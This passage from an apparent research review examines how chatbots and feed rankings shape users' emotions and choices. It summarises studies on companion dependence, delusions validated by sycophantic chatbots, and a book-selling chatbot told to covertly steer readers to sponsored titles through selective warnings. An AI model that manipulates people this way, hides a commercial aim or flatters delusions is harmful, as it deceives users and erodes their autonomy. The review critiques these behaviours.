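The trials are even less able to show that people became addicted. Both paid participants to talk to an AI every day, so daily use didn't show that they had lost control. Reddit users' accounts of failed attempts to cut down are better evidence of lost control, but those users had diagnosed themselves.

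Other researchers are more willing to use these terms. In an essay described in a Harvard article, De Freitas applies the same four markers of attachment to AI companions. He argues that people's relationships with these companions draw on the psychological systems that govern how humans give and receive care. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their viewpoint article is based on emerging clinical observations.

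*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* says the distress of Replika users who lost erotic roleplay resembles withdrawal, but accepts that it may not be a diagnosable condition. The comparison is weak, because people also grieve for friends and pets, and the reactions to changed chatbots that Boles describes sound much more like bereavement. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* finds that existing evidence doesn't establish dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

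A user can lose autonomy without being diagnosed with an addiction, though a diagnosis matters for treatment and perhaps for insurance. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes a more useful distinction, between people who use a chatbot for casual enjoyment and people who use it for the same amount of time because it has become central to how they manage distress. Their autonomy depends on how strongly they rely on the chatbot and whether they keep control over their use. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening, likes doing so and could stop has lost no autonomy, while someone who keeps resolving to stop and can't has lost some.

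### Reports of delusions and deaths

The most serious harms don't appear in the trials. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to The Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from people describing harm they had experienced, and the other 90 came mostly from relatives and partners.

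Clinicians who read the reports judged that 102 clearly described delusions, most often grandiose ones. In 50 of these, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Almost half of the 102 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Across all the reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot (20%), and emotional support accounted for another 18%.

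These percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm their users. The group asked for accounts of harm, so people who weren't harmed had no reason to write. The 55% with delusions is a share of reports, and nobody knows how many users those reports represent. The researchers couldn't verify the accounts or make diagnoses, and the clinicians agreed only moderately about which ones described delusions. Some people may have turned to a chatbot because they were already becoming ill or isolated, and 55% of those reporting harm to themselves had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis.

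Most of the dated cases began in mid-2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI had released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and introduced memory across chats that April. Growing use of chatbots could also explain the timing.

The reports nevertheless describe a plausible way for harm to happen. A chatbot that tends to agree will sometimes agree with a delusion, and someone who has withdrawn from other people has fewer chances to hear an objection. This could harm the person's autonomy as well as their wellbeing, because people can hardly decide by their own values while they believe a delusion.

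The absence of such cases from the trials is not reassuring either. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots triggered a severe delusion in one in 10,000 users. A trial of 2,028 people would have about an 82% chance of including no such case, even if it ran long enough for the delusion to develop. At the same rate, there would be 90,000 cases among the 900 million people who Morrin and colleagues say use ChatGPT each week. To find the real rate, researchers would need to follow a very large, defined group of users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

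## Recommendations: social media feeds and shopping assistants

A social media feed can change how its users feel by determining what they see, even if it never talks to them the way a companion chatbot does.

Recommendations can be emotional in two ways. A recommender can select emotional items, such as a series of furious posts about employers for someone who has had a bad day. It can also describe items emotionally, as when a shopping assistant tells someone that a retraining course will change their life. Social media feeds mostly select items, while shopping assistants can do both.

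*Sentiment-Aware Recommendation Systems in E-Commerce* (2025), a review, describes shopping chatbots that look for frustration or satisfaction in a customer's messages and adjust their tone. It also mentions the idea of recommending a comforting product to someone whose messages are very negative, though it says this work is at an early stage. If the person who came home upset used such a chatbot, their mood could affect what it offered and how it described the offer.

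### How an infuriating post reaches the top

Social media feeds typically rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response to each post, including reposting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). A simple version of such a system multiplies the probability of each response by a weight and adds up the results.

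Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1, lingering 2 and a reply 10, because replies start conversations that bring people back. The person thinking of quitting could see either a post about a boss who sacked someone by text message or a guide to working out how long savings will last. All the figures are invented.

| | Post about the boss | Savings guide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 4% | 8% |
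| Chance of lingering | 8% | 10% |
| Chance of a reply | 3% | 0.5% |
| Engagement score | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Chance the person would say they want more posts like it | 20% | 70% |

The post about the boss scores 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.50 and goes to the top. The person is more likely to like the guide, linger on it and say they want more like it, but they are six times as likely to reply to the post that angers them. The order depends on the weights, and the guide would rank first if a reply counted for less than 3.2 likes.

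This formula has no term for anger, and the software treats a reply that says "this is disgusting" the same as one that says "thank you". The ranking can therefore favour posts that anger users even if nobody at the company wants that. Preference training can make a chatbot sycophantic in much the same way.

The responses of a few very active users can also change what everyone else sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback. Each click adds one point to a news article's popularity, and the article gets a bonus if the reader also highlights it (the equivalent of liking or sharing it). At the highest bonus considered, one highlighted click counted as much as 101 ordinary clicks.

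In simulations and an experiment with hundreds of people, D'Ignazi and colleagues found that readers with extreme political views highlighted articles more often, which moved the articles they preferred up the ranking. More moderate readers then saw those articles near the top and clicked on them more. However, the study measured how politically extreme the articles were, not how emotional. The experiment also combined the ranking bonus for highlights with personalized rankings, so it can't separate their effects.

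### What Twitter users said they wanted

People may reply to infuriating posts because they enjoy them, in which case the ranking gives them what they want. To find out, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the US in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from.

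The table shows how the tweets Twitter's ranking selected differed from the most recent ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings of the most recent tweets varied.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

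The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more sadness and anxiety. Readers felt slightly sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier (0.12 standard deviations), so the ranking seems to have favoured strong feelings in general, and anger most. The political tweets it selected made readers think worse of their political opponents.

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, and the ranking failed to match what people wanted only for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

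Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see of the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ones Twitter's ranking picked, and they made people happier. But the list contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side and left hostility towards their opponents about the same.

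Someone might therefore endorse a feed on reflection and still get a one-sided picture from it. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility towards opponents fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side. So the two goals do not always conflict, although twenty tweets is far fewer than a platform can choose from.

Saying whether you want more tweets like the one you just read takes only slightly more thought than lingering on it. The audit also covered a single moment. Over the years, users may have learned to write tweets that the ranking promotes and may have followed accounts that it showed them, so even the most recent tweets may partly reflect its influence. The comparison could therefore understate the ranking's total effect.

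### Moving hostile posts up and down

The audit compared lists of tweets without changing anyone's feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did change feeds. In it, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 US election campaign installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds without X's involvement.

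A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and classed it as hostile if it had at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Occasional questions in the feed asked people to rate how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100.

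People who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.05 points less angry than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.42 to 7.68) and 3.68 points less sad. Those who saw more hostile posts were 5.13 points angrier and 4.38 points sadder than the control group. Neither group showed a detectable change in calm or excitement.

The extension moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day and added only 11, yet the two changes in anger were almost the same size. This is probably because any question came shortly after an added hostile post, so people were largely reporting their reaction to something they had just read. The five points therefore reflect momentary anger and may overstate the effect on a whole evening's mood.

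The researchers surveyed participants the day after the experiment and found no significant effect on emotions. Participants rated how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the previous week, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time". Several small flashes of anger might not change someone's answer. The researchers suggest that the emotional effects were short-lived, which is plausible, but the result doesn't prove that they disappeared.

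Feelings towards the other party still differed the next day. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer towards it than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.48 points colder. The differences are small, but a ranking's effect on attitudes can evidently remain after the anger that came with it has faded or been forgotten. Most participants (74.2%) hadn't noticed any change in their experience of X.

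Neither change significantly affected how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reposted. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, also reports a reduction in polarization without a loss of engagement. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. A company that ranks by engagement may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political ones, and it might lose little by showing political posts that are less hostile.

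A feed can also have lasting effects through the accounts people follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly switched X's ranking on for some users of the chronological feed and off for some users of the ranked one. According to Nature Asia, switching it on increased engagement and moved people towards more conservative policy priorities, while switching it off had little effect. The University of St.Gallen explains that people had begun following conservative activists the ranking had shown them, and kept following them after the ranking was switched off. The study concerns political opinions rather than emotions, but it suggests that people can't always undo a feed's influence by changing a setting.

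### A chatbot that sells books

Unlike a social media feed, which shows posts as their authors wrote them, a shopping chatbot writes its own descriptions, so a company can use it to promote a product within what looks like advice.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this works in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the US to choose a book, which the readers expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

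Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others used a chatbot, built on one of five leading models, which showed five books at a time. In the neutral version, the sponsored book came first but kept its usual catalogue description. In the persuasive versions, the researchers instructed the model to steer people towards sponsored books. One of these carried "Sponsored" labels and warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products. In another, the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing.

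| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Kept the book | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading chat with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuading chat, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%. The search page and the neutral chatbot didn't differ significantly, so putting the shop inside a conversation had little effect. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 percentage points. The five models didn't differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

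The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval, corrected for multiple comparisons, runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The researchers also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so other differences between the two groups could have affected the comparison. Still, even a 15.2-point reduction would leave the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

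Chatbot users rated their experience higher than search users did, but the neutral and persuading versions of the chatbot both scored 4.16 out of 5. As in Rahman and colleagues' study of stock advice, the ratings did not reveal the steering.

### Who noticed, and who kept the book

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot or search page had favoured. They calculated what share of the books each person named were sponsored, counting people who had noticed no bias as zero. The average was 17.9% for the persuading chatbot, 9.5% when it concealed its aim and 35.1% with labels.

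Most people missed the steering because they did not suspect it. When people did notice bias in the unlabelled persuading chat, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. People who looked for the steering could therefore see it, but shoppers who think a chatbot is impartial have little reason to look.

The low figure with labels is harder to interpret. These participants had received a warning and could see the labels, yet about 60% reported no bias. Some may have overlooked the labels. Others may reasonably have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't apply this knowledge to what the chatbot said about them. A label shows which product someone has paid to promote, but not that the chatbot's warning about the book next to it is also part of the advertisement.

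Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, because the people it persuaded valued their books as much as those who had chosen more freely did. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people in every group preferred a dollar. A simpler explanation is that the books offered were all fairly good matches for what people had asked for, so those steered to a different one lost little.

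The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again between the same book and a dollar. In the persuading chat, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, about 17%. In the search group, 10 of 133 did, about 8%. This second choice is the closest the study came to testing whether people endorsed their decision on reflection, and most of those who had kept their book stood by it. But nobody could switch to a different book, so the results don't show how many people wished they had picked another one.

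The chatbot appeared to advise readers, but a random draw determined which books it praised and which it warned against. This did not respect people's judgment, even if nobody ended up with a bad book. Akbulut and colleagues call this a process harm. The same behavior could easily cause an outcome harm too if the choice were a loan or a retraining course instead of a $7 book.

### How much of the persuasion was emotional?

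Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' techniques into eleven kinds, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three language models then labelled every description in the persuading chats, and a technique counted as present only if all three marked it.

In the unlabelled persuading chat, descriptions of sponsored books were 96 percentage points more likely than those of other books to use superlatives, commands or emotional language that went beyond the catalogue description. They were also 67 words longer on average and sounded more confident.

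The researchers then examined which techniques predicted that someone would choose a sponsored book. Each figure below estimates how much the chance of choosing one rises when the chatbot uses the technique entirely in the sponsored books' favour, compared with treating all the books alike.

| Technique | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats or warnings about other books | +20.9 | +10.9 to +31.0 |
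| Flat, minimal descriptions of other books | +18.9 | +7.7 to +30.0 |
| Linking sponsored books to the user's tastes | +11.8 | +3.8 to +19.8 |
| Emotional praise of sponsored books | −8.0 | −22.4 to +6.5 |

The first three associations are statistically significant and the last is not. Because the data suffer from a ceiling effect, the last result doesn't rule out that emotional praise works. If, for example, 98 of 100 shoppers hear lavish praise for the sponsored book, only two are left to show what happens without it, which is too few to learn much from. Warnings about other books varied more between conversations, so their association with people's choices was easier to detect.

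The analysis also left out the neutral chatbot, which described all the books in much the same way. The persuading version added praise, warnings and everything else at once, so praise could account for a good part of the 34-point increase without showing up in the table.

The associations also don't show that warnings cause people to choose sponsored books. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot, but the model selected the techniques used in each conversation. If someone says they hate long novels, for example, the model may warn them about the long ones, which they would probably have avoided anyway. When the researchers analyzed the techniques together with several measures of writing style, no technique or measure remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

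A separate word-counting measure of emotional tone also did not predict people's choices, while confident language did. This is slightly better evidence that emotional wording mattered less, because a score from 0 to 100 can vary more than a yes-or-no label. But counting words is a crude way to measure emotion. The label for emotional praise also covers more than emotion, since it includes commands to read a book even if they are emotionally flat.

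Disparagement may also work partly through emotion. "It's not for everyone" contains hardly any emotional language, but it can make a reader worry about being disappointed. It can also be useful, as when a bookseller says it about a slow book to help a customer decide. The chatbot's warnings were misleading because it attached them mostly to unsponsored books. Such selective warnings are manipulative even if the reader feels nothing, so a safeguard that checked only for emotional language would miss much of this manipulation.

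### Experiments that change the tone

A better test would keep the product and the facts the same and vary only the emotion in the description. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) comes closest. The researchers invented 35 films, and 292 people each rated how much they wanted to watch seven of them, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated the films without an advertisement, then with a neutral AI-written one, and finally with one in a neutral, formal, authoritative, humorous or romantic tone. The researchers defined the romantic tone as passionate and emotionally rich.

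Tone made no significant difference overall (p = 0.18), but opposite reactions may have cancelled out in the averages. Older people tended to lower their ratings after a romantic advertisement and raise them after a formal one, with correlations of about 0.31 in each case. Men tended to raise their ratings after the romantic version and women to lower theirs, but this pattern was weak. One participant gave higher scores because of the "richer and more expressive language", while another found the language overdone and lost interest.

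If emotional wording attracts some people and repels others, a company could gain by matching the tone to the customer. But each tone had only 47 to 74 participants, who were rating imaginary films for the third time and had nothing to gain or lose. The advertisements also did not respond to anything the participants said, whereas a chatbot can respond to a customer's mood.

Experiments with conversational assistants have mostly tested other tasks. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave some people an assistant that opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. On its own, this warmth made the assistant less persuasive than a neutral version. But the task was to approve or reject a city's budget for flood protection, where emojis may seem more out of place than in a chat about novels.

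No published experiment appears to have varied only a shopping chatbot's emotional tone and measured what people bought. Salvi and colleagues' platform would suit such an experiment well. Researchers could tell the model to praise sponsored books warmly in some chats and plainly in others, and never to disparage the unsponsored books.

Such an experiment would be most useful for expensive purchases, where people seem to want more emotional support. *Recommendation-as-Experience* (Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2026) asked 168 people what they would want from a conversational recommender in imagined situations. The share who rated emotional and social alignment as important rose from 1% for cheap items to 18% for expensive ones. More people wanted explanations, and their share rose from 9% to 42%.

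Participants also preferred to decide when the system should explain its choices or suggest something new. Mahmud and colleagues didn't ask who should control the system's emotional tone, because they defined emotional support as the system's response to users' implicit cues. Other researchers are designing conversational recommenders to encourage reflection, but a recommender that adjusts its tone to customers' moods without asking gives them no say in how it appeals to their feelings.

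## Decision tasks: personal, moral and financial advice

Some advice from AI, such as medical advice, can be checked for accuracy. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots tend to give the public inaccurate medical information. Financial advice can sometimes be checked too. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane that used standard economic models of saving, spending and investing as a benchmark. The researchers had 1,000 adults write their own requests for advice, then simulated people following the answers from age 22 to 89. The advice would bring people closer to the benchmark, although the AI was poor at adjusting spending after a change in income.

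The decision to quit a job has no such benchmark. Two people with the same savings and the same manager may reasonably choose differently because they differ in how much risk or misery they will tolerate. Rahman and colleagues call decisions like this preference-sensitive.

An AI's influence is especially hard to study in decision tasks. If an AI recommends a choice and the person makes it, a researcher can't count that as a mistake, and the person may have been about to make the same choice anyway. The researcher has to record what the person thought beforehand, measure how far they moved towards the AI's position, and compare that shift with the shift among people who talked to a different version of the AI.

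### Measuring movement between defensible answers

In the stock-ranking experiment, the 240 participants ranked three real pharmaceutical companies, labelled A, B and C. For each company, they saw market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. Their first rankings included all six possible orders, so there was no obvious favourite.

The AI, GPT-5.4, then argued for one of the six orders. The software assigned these in rotation, whatever the participant had chosen, and the AI presented the result as its own judgment. To measure disagreement, Rahman and colleagues added up how many places each stock would have to move to turn one ranking into the other:

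distance = |difference in A's position| + |difference in B's position| + |difference in C's position|

| Participant's ranking | Distance if the AI argues for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 |
| A, C, B | 2 |
| B, C, A | 4 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 |

Someone who starts with B, A, C and ends with A, B, C has moved 2 towards the AI's ranking. Because the software rotated through all six orders, the average distance at the start should have been 16/6, or 2.67, and it was 2.65. If people had reshuffled the stocks at random after the conversation, the average would have stayed about the same. A fall in the average therefore suggests the AI moved people towards its ranking.

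### Personal arguments and a matching manner

The experiment varied two kinds of personalization separately, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. Style-based personalization matched the AI's style to the participant's personality, so a strong extravert might get exclamation marks and emojis. Context-based personalization tied the arguments to the participant's job, age, income, household and values. In every version, the AI used the same evidence and followed the same steps, such as conceding a strength of the second-ranked stock before defending the top-ranked one.

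| Result | Style not matched | Style matched | General arguments | Personal arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in willingness to invest, towards the AI's view (points) | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Felt influenced (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI was right (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |

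The average distance from the AI's ranking fell from 2.63 to 1.15 with personal arguments and from 2.67 to 1.69 with general arguments. Personal arguments multiplied the odds of moving further towards the AI by 2.04 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds does not double the chance.

Matching a person's style had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the style matched, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and their final rankings were no closer to the AI's.

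Neither kind of personalization detectably changed the seven ratings of the AI. For personal arguments, an exploratory test suggested that any effect on six of the ratings was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The effect on the seventh, likeability, was unclear, though if anything people liked the AI slightly less.

The third row of the table makes the headline result less dramatic. On scales from 0 to 100, the gap between people's willingness to invest in the AI's top stock and in its bottom one grew by about 27 points, whether or not the AI's arguments used personal details. The AI was evidently persuasive without those details, which may have changed how people ranked the stocks without making anyone more willing to invest. But the ratings varied widely between people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several points between the two kinds of argument.

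Personal arguments can be legitimate, and a good financial adviser takes a client's age into account. But the AI used the same personal facts to support whichever ranking it had been given. It could tell a 60-year-old that a steady company suits someone close to retirement, or that a growing one suits someone whose savings must last thirty years. Either point may be fair, but the AI's choice between them was not evidence of which stock suited the client. Participants didn't know this, so the AI was not as open with them as rational persuasion requires.

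Participants noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognize influence without resisting it. That is true, but someone convinced by a good argument would also report being influenced, and would have no reason to resist. A better test would have been to ask participants for a third ranking after revealing that the AI's ranking had been assigned in advance. The researchers revealed this only at the end, so nobody knows how many participants would have kept their new choice.

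The experiment is also only weak evidence that an AI's manner never matters. Participants noticed the personal arguments far more than the matched style, nobody had money at stake, and the conversations lasted ten minutes at most. The next section discusses an experiment that compares financial with emotional dilemmas.

### Personality, disagreement and expertise

Earlier experiments also found that an AI's personality can change how people feel about it without changing what they choose. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Ruijten in which matching a system's style to the user's personality made people view it more favourably but did not make it more persuasive. A dominant style was more persuasive, although people liked it less.

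In the charitable-giving study by Genç and colleagues, the chatbot's personality didn't change average donations, but pessimistic chatbots lowered people's mood and their sympathy for the cause. People in a worse mood then tended to give more, perhaps to feel better. Opposing emotional effects like these can cancel out on average, so personality may still have affected some individuals' choices.

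Eder and colleagues found that people rated models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, but changed their opinions least after talking to them. This is partly because they already agreed with those models.

The same arithmetic affects the stock rankings. Participants who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards it, even though they were less likely to think it was right, but they also had further to move. As a share of their initial distance from the AI's ranking, they moved about as much as participants who started closer. Strong initial disagreement therefore doesn't seem to have made people more or less suggestible.

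Investing experience may give some protection against the AI's influence. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared the 152 participants who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The less experienced group felt more influenced (5.14 against 4.29 out of 7) and gained more confidence in their rankings (8.8 points against 4.0). More of them also changed their ranking (52.0% against 38.6%), but this difference was not significant after correction. The experienced investors seemed less influenced even though they trusted the AI's morals more.

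The analysis found no reliable evidence that personal arguments worked better on novices than on experts, but it relied on people's own view of their expertise. For a decision such as quitting a job, it isn't obvious who the experts would be, because a careers adviser knows the job market but only the employee knows what the job is like day to day.

### Influence without a recommendation

A developer might try to avoid these problems by having the AI raise considerations and leave the decision to the user. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such an AI still changes people's priorities. In the study, 200 US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas posted online. In one, the poster had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

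Participants wrote about the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before writing about the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without making recommendations or promoting values. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the post.

After each dilemma, participants rated 19 short descriptions of people from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The descriptions came from the PVQ-RR, a standard questionnaire about values. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores measured which values mattered more to that person than others. They then calculated a personal-focus score:

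personal focus = average for openness to change and self-enhancement − average for conservation and self-transcendence

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The effect of a conversation is the change in this score among people who chatted minus the change among people who read the summary. For example, if chatters went from −0.4 to +0.1 and readers from −0.4 to −0.3, the effect would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

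The actual effects were 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. All three groups started the conversation with a slight social focus and ended it with a slight personal one. Most of the change came from people giving self-enhancement a higher priority, and they did not report caring much less about others.

The shift was brief. After the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes, the three groups differed from the readers by only −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none of these differences was significant. Participants' ratings of the AI did not predict whose values had shifted.

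Rahman, Sadek and Desai suggest that the models may lean towards the individualist values common in Western countries, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, and a chatbot could bring up points that the summary left out. Extra thinking time or new ideas may therefore explain some of the shift.

The researchers found that people reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but did not score which option people recommended, so the study also does not show that anyone gave different advice. The dilemmas also belonged to strangers. Still, timing matters, because someone who asks a chatbot what to consider and resigns in the same sitting would be deciding while the shift was strongest, whereas someone who waits until the next day probably would not.

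*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomized trial of a longer career programme by Soh and colleagues, in which students, and later a larger online sample, reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in a written journal. Those who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans. This could be a loss if the chatbot talked them out of something they cared about, or a gain if their plans were bad, and a questionnaire about commitment can't show which it was.

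The effects of deliberate moral persuasion may last longer than six minutes. Rahman, Sadek and Desai cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments affected those judgments for two weeks. A neutral chatbot had no such effect, although people found the two about equally likeable and convincing.

However, *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that when Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, few people adopted the poorly justified advice. This is reassuring about bad arguments, but less reassuring about the stock experiment, where the AI gave reasonable arguments for a conclusion chosen in advance.

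### How many people follow personal advice

In the largest of these trials, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and said whether they had followed any advice.

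Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had. The share was 77.7% when the AI had the person's background details and questionnaire answers, and 73.6% when it did not. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial for a figure of up to 79%. This higher figure may describe a single group or come from a later version of the trial's paper.

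People followed health advice most often (73.0%) and career advice least often (64.8%). They were not clearly more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% followed advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was.

These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Someone who already planned to talk to their manager would count as following the chatbot's advice if it suggested the same thing. In the control group, which chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed advice. People may also misremember, or say what they think researchers want to hear. The 4-point difference made by personal details is smaller but more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned who got the personalized version.

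Flattery may have made people more likely to follow the advice. The overall measure of sycophancy did not predict whether they followed it, but in an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to do so. The researchers did not vary the amount of flattery, so people who were already keen on the advice may have prompted more flattery from the chatbot.

Following the advice brought no measurable benefit compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, wellbeing was slightly lower among people who had discussed a personal issue, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about it. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 on a combined wellbeing score (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group.

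The advice may still have been useful. Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one, and good advice about a pension or a difficult conversation may not make anyone happier within three weeks. But the result does mean that a high rate of following advice isn't evidence that the advice was good for people. Luettgau and colleagues also blocked potentially harmful replies before participants could see them. These were only 0.09% of what the model wrote, but ordinary products may not have the same filter.

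### Should a decision aid respond to emotion?

In all these experiments, the AI gave advice or helped people think without special equipment for reading their feelings. Philosophers and ethicists disagree about whether decision-support software, which analyses a situation and recommends a course of action, should have such equipment.

In *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities?*, Tretter (2024) argues for giving AI systems these capabilities, using the example of a military commander who is more likely to misjudge a situation and act hastily under severe stress. A system that detected the stress could warn the commander, suggest a pause or recommend that someone else take over temporarily. The same system might also stop a stressed person from resigning by email late at night.

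Tretter wants decisions to involve a balanced amount of emotion rather than none. Worry can make people more careful, and empathy can make their choices more humane. A system that ignored someone's dread of going to work might recommend staying in the job because the salary is good. Tretter suggests estimating the balanced amount from how people typically react in a given situation or how a particular person reacts across many situations.

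The intensity of an emotion doesn't show whether it suits the situation. Someone whose manager has just humiliated them may be very upset with good reason. A benchmark based on their own history could instead miss a problem. After a year in a miserable job, dread would look normal for them, so the system wouldn't mention it.

Tretter mainly worries about agency. Even without emotional abilities, a system that has analysed more data than its user is hard to contradict. A doctor may follow its recommendation against their own experience, especially if they would have to justify refusing and a feeling wouldn't count as a reason. If the system also reads emotions, other people can attribute the doctor's disagreement to stress. Similarly, an app might dismiss every objection from the person thinking of quitting as the result of a bad day.

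Loss of agency also blurs responsibility. The more a system shapes a decision, the less fair it is to hold the user fully responsible, but it is unclear how much responsibility passes to the developer or to the institution that chose the system. Tretter's overall answer is "yes, but…", accepting emotional abilities if there is a broad public debate about their use and if safeguards for agency, responsibility and trust are in place from the start, which leaves most of the disagreement to be resolved through those safeguards.

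One defence is to let the system comment on the user's state but never on the decision. The user would keep formal authority, but the system might still influence their judgment, since people's priorities in the value-shift study changed even when the models recommended nothing.

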